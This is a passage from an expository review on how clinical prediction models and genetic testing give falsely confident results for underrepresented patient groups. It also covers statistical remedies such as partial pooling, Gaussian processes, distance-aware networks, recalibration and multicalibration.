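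Based on these figures, average uncertainty relative to a patient who has a scan should be 1 + 0.45 × 0.422 = 1.19 for rural patients and 1 + 0.10 × 0.422 = 1.04 for specialist hospital patients. This would make it 14% higher for rural patients, so missing scans account for nearly all of the reported 15.3% difference.

Rural patients weren't underrepresented in the simulation either, since they made up 30% of the data, the same share as specialist hospital patients. The experiment tests the effect of poor records, which mostly add aleatoric uncertainty. Anthonio and colleagues also found no gap between men and women, and they take this as evidence that the network responds to unequal resources and not to demographic traits. But they describe no difference in data quality between the sexes in the simulation, so there was no reason to expect a gap.

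The network was slightly more accurate for the rural patients (85.5% against 82.6%), but with around 300 patients in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Anthonio and colleagues see the similar accuracy as proof that measuring uncertainty can expose a problem that measuring accuracy misses. It is at least as plausible that the extra uncertainty had little to do with how often the network was wrong about rural patients. Still, the simulation demonstrates a useful design, because a network that becomes less certain when a scan is missing is safer than one that substitutes an average and stays just as certain.

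*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used data from more than 250,000 critical-care admissions in two databases. It measured how much two types of model, a random forest and a logistic regression, disagreed about patients in each group, and combined this with how serious the group's outcomes were. The models disagreed about patients with cardiac diagnoses in both databases. A smaller group, defined by both age and a cardiac diagnosis, also had a high estimate, but it was too uncertain for the group to count as a priority.

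### Small groups are hard to audit

The small size of that last group limited what the audit could show, as it does in calibration checks.

Some common measures of calibration make a model look worse calibrated for small groups even when it isn't. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins, such as all those between 15% and 25%, and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequencies. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 20% risk for 2,000 majority patients and 20 minority patients. By chance alone, the observed frequency will differ from 20% by an average of about 0.7 percentage points in the majority and 7 points in the minority. Because the differences are absolute, chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and the model appears ten times worse calibrated for the minority.

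Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, trained networks to recognise malignant lesions in a Brazilian collection of skin photographs with about 20 times as many cases with light skin as with dark skin. They repeated the experiment with 25 different divisions of the data. On several measures, the networks appeared worse calibrated for dark skin, but the differences disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one.

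Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so Ricci Lara and colleagues checked their explanation with a million artificial cases whose true probabilities they knew. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected calibration error was significantly different when they used only 10% of the test cases. Sample size affected well-calibrated models most, because their real calibration errors were too small to outweigh the chance ones. Measures based on how much recalibrating the model improves its predictions depended much less on sample size.

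This doesn't establish that the networks were equally well calibrated for dark skin. Based on the proportions in the data, each test set would contain only about 14 images of dark skin, too few to rule out even a large calibration error.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence for a problem as reassurance. Coombs, Orlando and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*, tested a tool that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit an emergency department within 60 days. They calculated a calibration factor for each group, where zero is ideal.

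| Race | Share of patients | Calibration factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 87% | 0.005 | −0.006 to 0.015 |
| Asian | 2% | 0.003 | −0.048 to 0.046 |
| Black | 1% | −0.064 | −0.134 to 0.011 |

All three intervals include zero, and Coombs and colleagues describe the tool as largely calibrated across racial groups, though they note that some intervals are wide. But the estimate for Black patients is 13 times as far from zero as the one for White patients, and its interval allows for an error twice as large again. Black patients made up 1% of the 2,385 patients in the evaluation, or about 24 people. Narrowing their interval to the width of the one for White patients would take roughly 50 times as many Black patients, or more than a thousand.

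The same problems apply to large language models that state their confidence in words. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in its answers to 500 medical questions in English and to the same questions in Swahili, and 90% of its English answers and 80% of its Swahili answers are correct. Its average confidence is the same in both languages but too high in Swahili. An auditor can find this only by checking the answers as well as the stated confidence. If the audit used only 20 Swahili questions and 16 answers were correct, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from 58% to 92%, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the model's confidence was justified.

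## What happens when false confidence reaches the clinic?

Suppose a clinic offers a preventive drug to everyone whose ten-year risk of heart disease exceeds 10%. Its model gives 500 women from a small minority a risk of 8%, but their true risk is 16%. Their doctors see no measure of uncertainty, so they rely on the 8% and don't prescribe the drug. About 80 of the women will develop heart disease within ten years. If the drug prevents a quarter of cases, it could have prevented about 20 of these.

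A model that misjudges risk repeats the mistake for every similar patient at every clinic that uses it, whereas doctors judging on their own may err in opposite directions. Doctors also have little chance of noticing the model's mistake, because even with a true risk of 16%, 84 of every 100 women stay healthy, and the others fall ill years after the decision.

The doctors might have ordered another test if they had seen an interval of 3% to 20%. An interval of 7% to 9% would probably have reassured them, although it would have been as wrong as the single number.

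### Harmless gene variants that looked dangerous

Genetic testing for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy went wrong in a similar way. This disease affects about 1 person in 500. It thickens the heart muscle without an obvious cause and can kill young athletes. In more than a third of patients, doctors find a gene variant that causes the disease, and they can then test relatives for the same variant.

Researchers investigate whether a genetic variant causes a disease by looking for it in patients and in unaffected people, called controls. They suspect a variant more if it appears in a patient but in none of the controls. But every population has harmless variants that are rare or absent elsewhere, so if the patient has African ancestry and the controls have European ancestry, a harmless variant can look like the cause of the disease.

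Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, searched public genetic data on 4,300 White and 2,203 Black Americans for variants that a leading database listed as causing hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. They found 94, and far more people carried them than such a rare disease could explain. Five common variants accounted for about three quarters of the excess. Each of the five occurred in 2.9% to 27.1% of Black Americans, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of White Americans. Even if every Black patient with the disease carried the most common variant, fewer than 1% of its Black carriers would have the disease.

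The researchers then checked the records of a large testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, it had reported one of two of these harmless variants as "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic" to seven patients. Five of the seven had African ancestry, and the records didn't give the ancestry of the other two. Only 8% of the laboratory's patients were Black. Reports for six more patients listed one of the same variants as having unknown or debated significance.

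Both variants had entered the medical literature through small studies. An American team found one, P82S, in a study of 31 patients and 85 controls, whose ethnic background it didn't describe. A French team found the other, G278E, in a study of 197 patients and 100 controls. Most of the French patients had European ancestry, but a member of the team told Manrai and colleagues that some had African ancestry.

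How many Black controls would have prevented the mistake? Manrai and colleagues simulated this for G278E, treating it as harmless if at least one control carried it. The variant is on 1.57% of the relevant chromosomes in Black Americans and 0.0122% in White Americans. Each person has two such chromosomes, so if a variant's frequency is q, the chance that n controls include at least one carrier is

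1 − (1 − q)²ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a study with 200 controls. Manrai and colleagues give about 50% for the case in the second row.

| White controls | Black controls | Chance that at least one carries G278E |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 5% |
| 180 | 20 | 49% |
| 150 | 50 | 80% |
| 105 | 95 | 95% |

By the same formula, 22 Black controls give as good a chance of exposing the error as roughly 2,800 White controls. Finding a single carrier among the controls would have given the researchers a reason to doubt their conclusion. It wouldn't always settle the question, because some people with a harmful variant never become ill.

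The researchers already had reason to doubt that the variant was rare, whatever their controls' ancestry. If none of 100 people carries a variant, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of the population carrying it is still about 3%, which is 15 times the share of people who have the disease. The false confidence came from assuming that a variant absent from a small sample was rare in the population.

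Most of the 13 patients in the laboratory's records really did have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, so the mistake was often about what caused the disease. Relatives who carried the harmless variant might have years of unnecessary heart checks and give up sports, while those without it might stop having checks even though the real cause could still run in the family. A patient with unclear symptoms might also get an implanted defibrillator he didn't need.

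Manrai and colleagues describe these as possible consequences and didn't follow the families. They couldn't tell from the records whether anyone had contacted the families after the laboratory reclassified the variants as benign. Seven patients at one laboratory also can't show how common such errors were. But the errors lasted a long time, and in 2016 the database still listed four of the five common variants as disease-causing.

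### The honest alternative

When the evidence is unclear, a laboratory can report a "variant of uncertain significance". The Boston laboratory, for example, reported P82S as pathogenic in 2005 but as being of unknown significance from 2006 to 2008. The label is the middle one of five, between "likely benign" and "likely pathogenic". It covers variants with a 10% to 90% probability of causing disease, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. About a third of reports from multi-gene tests include at least one such variant.

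Patients from less-studied populations more often receive the label "variant of uncertain significance". *Variant of Uncertain Significance Patterns among Patients with Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* (Francis, Tavtigian and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,980 Americans who had colorectal cancer before age 50. One laboratory had tested all of them for the same 14 genes between 2012 and 2016, so differences in the tests can't explain the differences between groups. The laboratory updated its classifications in March 2024.

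| Group | Patients | Had an uncertain variant reclassified | Still had an uncertain variant in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,979 | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Hispanic | 344 | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Black | 311 | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Asian | 220 | 18.2% | 10.5% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 126 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Ashkenazi Jewish patients were the smallest group in the study but had the fewest uncertain variants. Geneticists have more information about their community than about many larger ones, so the number of uncertain variants seems to depend on how well researchers have studied a population rather than on its share of the patients.

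Racial categories can hide some of these differences. Farooqi, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels*, estimated the ancestry of 597 cancer patients from their DNA. The odds of having an uncertain variant were about twice as high for patients with mainly East Asian or Middle Eastern ancestry as for those with mainly European ancestry. For example, if 45% of the European group had one, doubled odds would mean 62% in the other two groups. The estimate for African ancestry was even higher, but with only 22 patients it could be due to chance. American statistics usually count people of Middle Eastern origin as White, so a comparison by race would miss their higher rate.

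Uncertain results are less of a burden if the same tests also find the cause of a patient's illness. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the two kinds of result in the records of 5,158 patients at two American medical centres. The ratio of uncertain variants to disease-causing ones varied threefold between racial groups.

In Britain, the problem continues even with much larger reference databases. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) examines software that searches a patient's genome for possible causes of a rare disease. The software discards variants that are too common in reference databases to cause such a disease, and specialists review the rest. Among 29,405 patients, those with East African ancestry had 2.8 times as many variants left to review as those with European ancestry. Their chance of getting a diagnosis was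 about the same after adjustment for other differences, but each variant on their lists was much less likely to provide one.

The databases grouped very different African populations together. When Tallman and colleagues added a British reference group that separated East, West and North African ancestry, they could remove 24% of the variants on the East African patients' lists without losing known diagnoses. Across all patients, the same step removed only 3%.

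### What an uncertain result costs

An uncertain variant shouldn't change a patient's treatment, but it can cause distress and sometimes leads to unnecessary surgery. Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, followed 326 patients at a Florida hospital who had cancer in one breast and could have had only the tumour removed. Of the 91 with an uncertain variant, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 (15%) of the 235 with a negative test. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, cancer stage and family history.

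Earlier studies of whole populations mostly found no such effect, and Nunez and colleagues present their finding as a hypothesis to test. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* also describes conflicting results and suggests that they may depend on how well doctors explain the label. If the label caused the whole ten-point difference in Florida, a group that received it 17 percentage points more often, as in the example above, would have almost two extra double mastectomies per 100 patients.

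Many patients with uncertain genetic test results wait years for a clearer answer. Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, followed 932 patients who had uncertain variants in genes linked to breast cancer. By the end of 2023, laboratories had reclassified 20% of the variants, after an average of 2.8 years, and 92% of those were reclassified as benign or likely benign. The share reclassified was 19% for White patients, 23% for Black patients and 27% for Asian patients, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

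The share of uncertain variants that are reclassified can be higher with more time. In the colorectal cancer study, the laboratory had reclassified 332 of 720 uncertain variants (46%) at least seven years after the tests. The share also depends on what researchers count. Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, counted each distinct variant once, however many patients had it, and found that a large American laboratory had reclassified only 7.3%.

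Mighton and colleagues report that between 75% and 95% of reclassified variants move towards benign. An uncertain variant doesn't necessarily have the same chance of being harmless, because the variants that laboratories have reclassified may differ from the rest. For example, a variant found in many healthy people is both easier to reclassify and more likely to be benign. In the data behind *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, 96.7% of variants never changed category, mostly because the laboratories had seen them only once and didn't analyse them again.

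The wait is dangerous for some patients. Francis and colleagues found that 30 patients had an uncertain variant that the laboratory later upgraded to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Twenty-six of them had no other known harmful variant in the 14 genes, so until the upgrade, their relatives had no specific variant to test for.

The new classification also has to reach the patient. *Imprecision medicine* found 26 cases in which a laboratory had updated a public database but never told the patient. Under official guidance, laboratories, doctors and patients share responsibility for these updates, but Andrew Stergachis, who helped lead the study, complains in the Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine* that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility". Good communication seems to help. In *Not Forgotten*, Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients whose variants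 had changed category, and many saw the news as a sign that someone was still looking after them.

Laboratories can also make the label "uncertain" more informative. Mighton and colleagues support dividing uncertain variants into low, middle and high categories, depending on how much evidence points towards harm. They recommend reporting uncertain variants that could explain a patient's symptoms, but generally not those found when screening healthy people.

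The uncertain label is still better than a false "pathogenic" because it gives relatives and doctors a reason to keep looking. But the same patients bear the burden of missing data in a different form, and only more data on their populations can remove it.

### Risk models that misjudge groups differently

A wrong risk estimate is harder to detect than a wrong genetic diagnosis, because no later discovery can show that one patient's estimated risk of 8% should have been 16%. To find such errors, researchers have to compare predictions with outcomes across whole groups.

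*Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) compared the risks predicted by three American models with recorded rates of diabetes, using data on almost 10,000 adults surveyed between 1999 and 2010. One of the models, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, came from a study whose participants were nearly all White, and it doesn't use race as an input. For adults in the first survey, it predicted that 7% of White people and 6% of Black people would develop diabetes within eight years. National records showed that 5% of White people and 8% of Black people did. The model therefore overestimated the risk for White people, underestimated it for Black people, and wrongly ranked White people as the higher-risk group.

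The ARIC model does use race, but it overestimated risk by an average factor of 2.3 for White people and 1.2 for Black people. If those factors held at every level of risk, a prediction of 20% would mean a true risk of about 9% for a White patient and 16% for a Black patient. A prevention programme that accepted everyone above 20% would take a White patient with a true risk of 9% and turn away a Black patient whose true risk was 15%.

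Few American clinics, if any, routinely use either of these two models. Doctors do use the third, the Prediabetes Risk Test, which flagged about half of all adults as high-risk. It predicted far more cases of diabetes than occurred over eight years, especially for White people. But the test is designed to detect existing diabetes or prediabetes, so new cases of diabetes aren't a fair check of its accuracy.

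Some of the apparent bias may also come from how the comparison handled age. Cronjé and colleagues took the observed rates from a separate surveillance system that adjusts for age, but the Black adults in the surveys were about five years younger on average than the White adults.

Having little data on a group can also lead to overtreatment. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which American doctors have long used to predict heart attacks and strokes, have separate formulas for Black and White patients. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023) point out in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* that the formulas for Black patients rest on fewer cases and probably fit chance patterns in them. The method also doesn't properly account for people who die of something else first, which may exaggerate Black patients' risk more than White patients' risk because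 Black Americans have higher death rates at a given age. The evaluation they reviewed gave no confidence intervals for how far predictions differed from outcomes, so they couldn't say for certain which group the equations serve better. Hispanic, Asian and Native American patients have no separate formulas, so their doctors have to use one developed for other people.

A small change in a patient's estimated kidney function can delay a transplant. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. American patients who aren't on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 got 21 instead, and so had to wait longer. A newer version of the equation omits race. But Siddique and colleagues note that removing race from other models has sometimes made bias worse,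 as it did in the diabetes screening study by Coots and colleagues.

### Doctors often follow confident advice that is wrong

A wrong prediction does less harm if the doctor notices the error, but experiments suggest that doctors often don't. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

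| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the suggestions didn't come from a real system, and the results may not carry over directly to practice.

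Ordinary practice may resemble the experiment in one respect. Suppose a model is right about 95% of majority patients but only 70% of a group that makes up 2% of patients. Among 500 patients, it will make about 25 errors in the majority and 3 in the small group. Even if a doctor learns of every error, the model will seem about 94% accurate, and she will have good reason to trust it. She will have had little chance to learn that she should trust it less for patients from the small group.

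Other studies also found that wrong advice can make doctors less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI. Junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong advice more often. People also defer more to an AI system when its answer is harder to check, as is likely for a patient with an unusual condition.

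Explanations don't reliably help doctors catch a language model's mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered questions about rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's answer. When that answer was biased, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The doctors also tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so some may have sensed a problem but been unable to correct it. The estimates are very imprecise, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to almost 6,000.

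Showing a model's confidence can help people decide when to rely on the model. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* by asking ordinary people to predict strangers' incomes. Participants who could see the model's confidence followed its high-confidence predictions more often than its low-confidence ones, but their final predictions weren't more accurate overall. A person can improve on a model's uncertain prediction only by knowing something the model doesn't. Doctors can often get such information by examining the patient or ordering a test, so the result may understate the benefit in medicine.

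Showing clinicians a model's confidence helps only if that confidence is lower where the model is more often wrong. A radiologist relying on the output probabilities in the mammography study by Lu and colleagues would have trusted the network most on images from the rarest scanners, where it performed worst.

Language models may add to the problem because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

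### What rules and reporting standards require

Reporting standards now cover differences between groups much more thoroughly than uncertainty about individual patients. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that an international group of researchers published in 2024, applies to studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers following it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. These intervals show how precisely researchers have measured a model's average performance in a group, not how uncertain its prediction is for an individual patient. The checklist also governs only reporting, so a study can satisfy it even if the model works badly for a minority, as long as the researchers report this.

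Patient advisers to the STANDING Together initiative wanted to know how uncertain predictions about them were. The initiative published voluntary recommendations at the end of 2024. It asks people who compile health datasets to describe who is in them and who is missing. It asks developers who use the data to identify groups at risk of harm, check how well the model works for them and report what remains uncertain.

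Siddique and colleagues developed ten questions to help reviewers judge whether a published model may be biased against a racial or ethnic group. Reviewers check, for example, whether the test data contain enough cases in each group and whether one group has more missing data than another. None of the questions concerns the uncertainty of individual predictions. When the researchers tried the questions on the Pooled Cohort Equations, they couldn't answer several because the developers hadn't published the necessary information.

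In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers test their devices on data that represent the intended patients and report results for subgroups such as age, sex and race, with confidence intervals. Even final FDA guidance isn't legally binding. The agency also can't regulate some risk calculators, because a 2016 law exempts certain software if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But a doctor can't learn from a formula alone how many patients like hers were in the data used to develop it.

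The European Union's AI Act goes further because its requirements are binding. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, it requires training and test data that sufficiently represent the people on whom developers intend the system to be used. Developers must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for specific groups. They must also design it so that its overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. Neither the Act nor TRIPOD+AI explicitly requires an uncertainty interval for each patient's prediction.

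As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2027 for these products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

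## How can a model be built or corrected to avoid false confidence?

The hospital with 8 complications among 20 minority patients could calculate an interval from those patients' records alone or from everyone's, and the first interval was eight times as wide. Using only the minority's records ignores a thousand other patients whose records may be relevant, while pooling all the records assumes that both groups have the same risk. Developers rarely have good reason to treat the groups' risks as either unrelated or identical.

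### Partial pooling

Partial pooling replaces this choice with a number, τ, for how much the true rates of different groups typically differ. Suppose group rates vary around the majority's 20% with a standard deviation of τ. The minority's observed rate of 40% has a sampling variance of 0.4 × 0.6 / 20 = 0.012. With a normal approximation, the analyst gives the minority's own data a weight of

w = τ² / (τ² + 0.012)

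Her estimate is 0.20 + w × (0.40 − 0.20), and its variance is w × 0.012.

| Typical difference between groups (τ) | Weight on the minority's own data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.17 to 0.58 |

Every row uses the same 20 patients, but the widest interval is five times as wide as the narrowest. If the minority's true rate is 40%, the intervals in the first two rows do not contain it. Partial pooling can therefore still produce false confidence, but it expresses the assumption responsible as a number that a reviewer can question.

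To estimate τ, analysts measure how much rates vary across several groups and subtract the variation that chance would cause. Suppose the hospital has five other groups of 100 patients each, with complication rates of 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%. The variance of these rates is 0.0040. Chance alone would produce about 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016, which leaves 0.0024. τ is the square root of that, or about 0.05.

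Five groups are too few to estimate τ reliably. Its 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.18, so the data are consistent with both the first and third rows of the table. If the five rates had been 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%, they would have varied less than expected by chance, and the best estimate of τ would have been zero. A program that used this estimate and ignored its uncertainty would return the fully pooled answer, which is overconfident.

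A safer approach is to average over the plausible values of τ. Suppose earlier research makes 0.02 and 0.10 equally likely. Data from the 20 minority patients shift those probabilities only slightly, to about 40% and 60%, and the combined estimate is 0.26 with an interval of 0.16 to 0.42. With few groups, the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions, so she should also report how it changes under others.

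Developers can pool each of a clinical model's many coefficients. *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (Do, Nandi and colleagues, 2021) fits a separate logistic regression for each group but penalizes differences between the groups' coefficients. Increasing the penalty from zero moves the groups from separate models toward a single shared one, so a strong penalty works like a small τ.

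One example is the risk of dying from COVID-19. Being overweight raises this risk particularly in adults under 65, whereas extra weight often helps older people survive a serious infection, so a single coefficient for both groups may suit neither. In simulations, the joint model's advantage over separate and shared models was clearest when the minority group was small. Besides borrowing evidence across groups, the joint model uses another penalty to push their error rates closer together. It produces only point estimates, so developers need a further step, such as the bootstrap, to get intervals.

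### Gaussian processes

Partial pooling requires someone to name the groups. A Gaussian process works instead from the similarity between a new patient and each training patient. The developer chooses a function k(x, x′), called a kernel, which states how strongly the predicted quantity should be related in two patients with features x and x′. Before any data arrive, the variance of the prediction for a patient with features x is k(x, x). Afterwards it is

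k(x, x) − k′(K + s²I)⁻¹k

K contains the kernel values for every pair of training patients. The list k contains the values for the new patient paired with each training patient, and k′ is the same list written as a row. The noise in individual outcomes has variance s², and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The term after the minus sign is the amount by which the training data reduce the variance. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, every entry in k is close to zero, so this term is also close to zero and the variance stays near its starting value.

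Suppose the starting variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the kernel falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2). The developer measures d in units of a length scale, which sets how different two patients must be before one patient's outcome is of little use in predicting the other's. If all m training patients have identical features, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−d²) × m/(m + 1).

| Training patients | Variance for an identical patient | One length scale away | Three length scales away |
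|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Increasing the number of records from 100 to 10,000 barely reduces the model's uncertainty about a patient one length scale away from them, and the records do not reduce it at all for a patient three length scales away. A model's uncertainty should behave this way when a hospital keeps collecting data on its majority population.

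The length scale matters as much here as τ does in partial pooling. Doubling it would reduce the variance in the middle row from 0.64 to 0.23 without any new data. Developers usually estimate the length scale from the training data, which mostly describe the majority.

A Gaussian process is also as confident about a minority patient as about majority patients with the same recorded features, because the distance between them is zero. Developers can fix this by including group membership in the kernel, but they must then decide how similar the groups are, which brings back the problem of choosing τ. The exact calculation also takes about eight times as long when the data double. The formula is for continuous outcomes, so models of yes-or-no outcomes need an approximation.

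### Distance-aware networks

Ordinary neural networks can represent very different patients as the same point internally, as in the earlier example where a network kept only the difference between two blood tests. Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent this. The best-known design, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how far each hidden layer can stretch its input. This keeps different patients apart, provided that each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with distance from the training patients (*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, 2022).

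The evidence for SNGP comes mainly from standard benchmarks. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble at estimating uncertainty about images and dialogue-system requests, and it ran as fast as a single network. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ranks it among the strongest single-network methods.

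But SNGP captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that SNGP leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. Another network might fit the training data equally well and give Beth a different risk, and the method would not reveal this.

The benchmarks are also weak evidence about small groups of patients, because a request that a dialogue system can't handle is more like one of Yang and colleagues' foreign images than an unusual patient. Preserving distances also doesn't guarantee that they are medically meaningful, since two X-rays can differ greatly in brightness but hardly at all in the small shadow that matters for diagnosis.

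### Ensembles as a remedy

Disagreement within an ensemble is an unreliable warning sign, but averaging the networks' predictions can still make them more accurate. Suppose each network's error for a group has a part b that all the networks share and a random part with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging M networks leaves a typical error of

√(b² + σ²/M)

Suppose ten networks share an error b of 5 percentage points on a small group, and their individual errors vary independently around it with a standard deviation σ of 10. Averaging their predictions reduces the typical error from 11.2 points to 5.9. If b is 10 and σ is 3, the error falls only from 10.4 to 10.0. An ensemble therefore helps a small group much more when its networks make different mistakes about the group than when they have all learned the same wrong pattern.

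Studies disagree about whether ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, narrow the performance gap between groups. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, 2023) found that adding networks improved performance more for minority groups than for the majority, even though all the networks had the same design and training data. Developers didn't need to know who belonged to which group. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), performance also improved for both groups, but one group gained more, and the gap between them widened by common measures.

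A hospital that cares most about its worst-served patients could welcome both results. But the results concern the networks' performance, not their uncertainty estimates, and the disagreement between networks still doesn't include the shared error b.

### Correcting a finished model group by group

Hospitals often buy a model or inherit one, and can't rebuild it. They can still compare its predictions with the outcomes of patients it wasn't trained on, and adjust it. Logistic recalibration replaces each patient's predicted log-odds with

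a + b × (original log-odds)

Changing a moves every prediction up or down, and changing b spreads the predictions out or draws them together. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that changing both improved a New York health system's model overall and across patient subgroups, and generally worked better than changing a alone.

A hospital can also estimate a separate correction for each group. Of the 200 patients in Beth's group whose predicted risk was 20%, 80 fell ill, so the hospital would raise the prediction to 40%, with an interval of about 33% to 47%. With only 20 such patients, 8 of whom fell ill, the interval would be 19% to 61%, so the right correction could be anything from none to a tripling of the predicted risk. The hospital would then have the same problem as the first analyst, and could again use partial pooling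 as a compromise. With a τ of 0.10, the corrected risk would be 29%.

### Multicalibration

Separate corrections for women and for Black patients may leave the predictions for Black women wrong. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as α-calibrated on a single group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group, the average true risk of the remaining members who receive any given prediction v is within α of v. A model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection.

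If α is 0.05, for example, the women who smoke and have a predicted risk of 20% must have an average true risk between 15% and 25%. The same must hold for all women, all smokers and any other group on the list. The list could consist of every group that four recorded features can define, whether or not those features are protected characteristics.

The correction loop has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions into narrow bins, such as 15% to 25%.
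2. For each group and bin with enough patients, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that cell by the difference.
4. Repeat until no cell needs a correction, because a shift in one group can upset another that overlaps with it.

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the overall prediction needs no correction, since exactly 20% fell ill. But 40% of the 200 patients in Beth's group fell ill, so the loop raises their predicted risk to 40%. Of the other 9,800 patients, whose predicted risk stays at 20%, 19.6% fell ill. If the tolerance is one percentage point, that difference is small enough for the loop to stop.

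The correction process always stops. If the average error in a cell of m patients is δ, shifting their predictions by δ reduces the total squared distance from the true risks by mδ². For Beth's group, that is 200 × 0.2² = 8. The total starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections are possible.

For new patients, the hospital has to apply the same corrections in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) does this by saving the corrections as a list of rules.

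Multicalibration corrects the average predicted risk in each listed group, but it does not solve the problem of thin evidence. It does not give any patient an uncertainty interval. If a patient belongs to a rare type that no listed group describes, errors for other patients can still cancel out the errors for that type.

### How much data multicalibration needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the necessary sample grows at most in proportion to

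log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is cheap, because only the logarithm of their number counts. But halving the tolerance α multiplies this upper limit by about 45, and including a group one tenth as large multiplies it by about 32.

Researchers have since found much more efficient methods. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, up to smaller factors, the best possible method for multicalibration needs a sample proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many patients for multicalibration and four times as many for ordinary calibration. The difference disappears for a fixed short list of groups, because developers can estimate the rate separately for every combination of group memberships.

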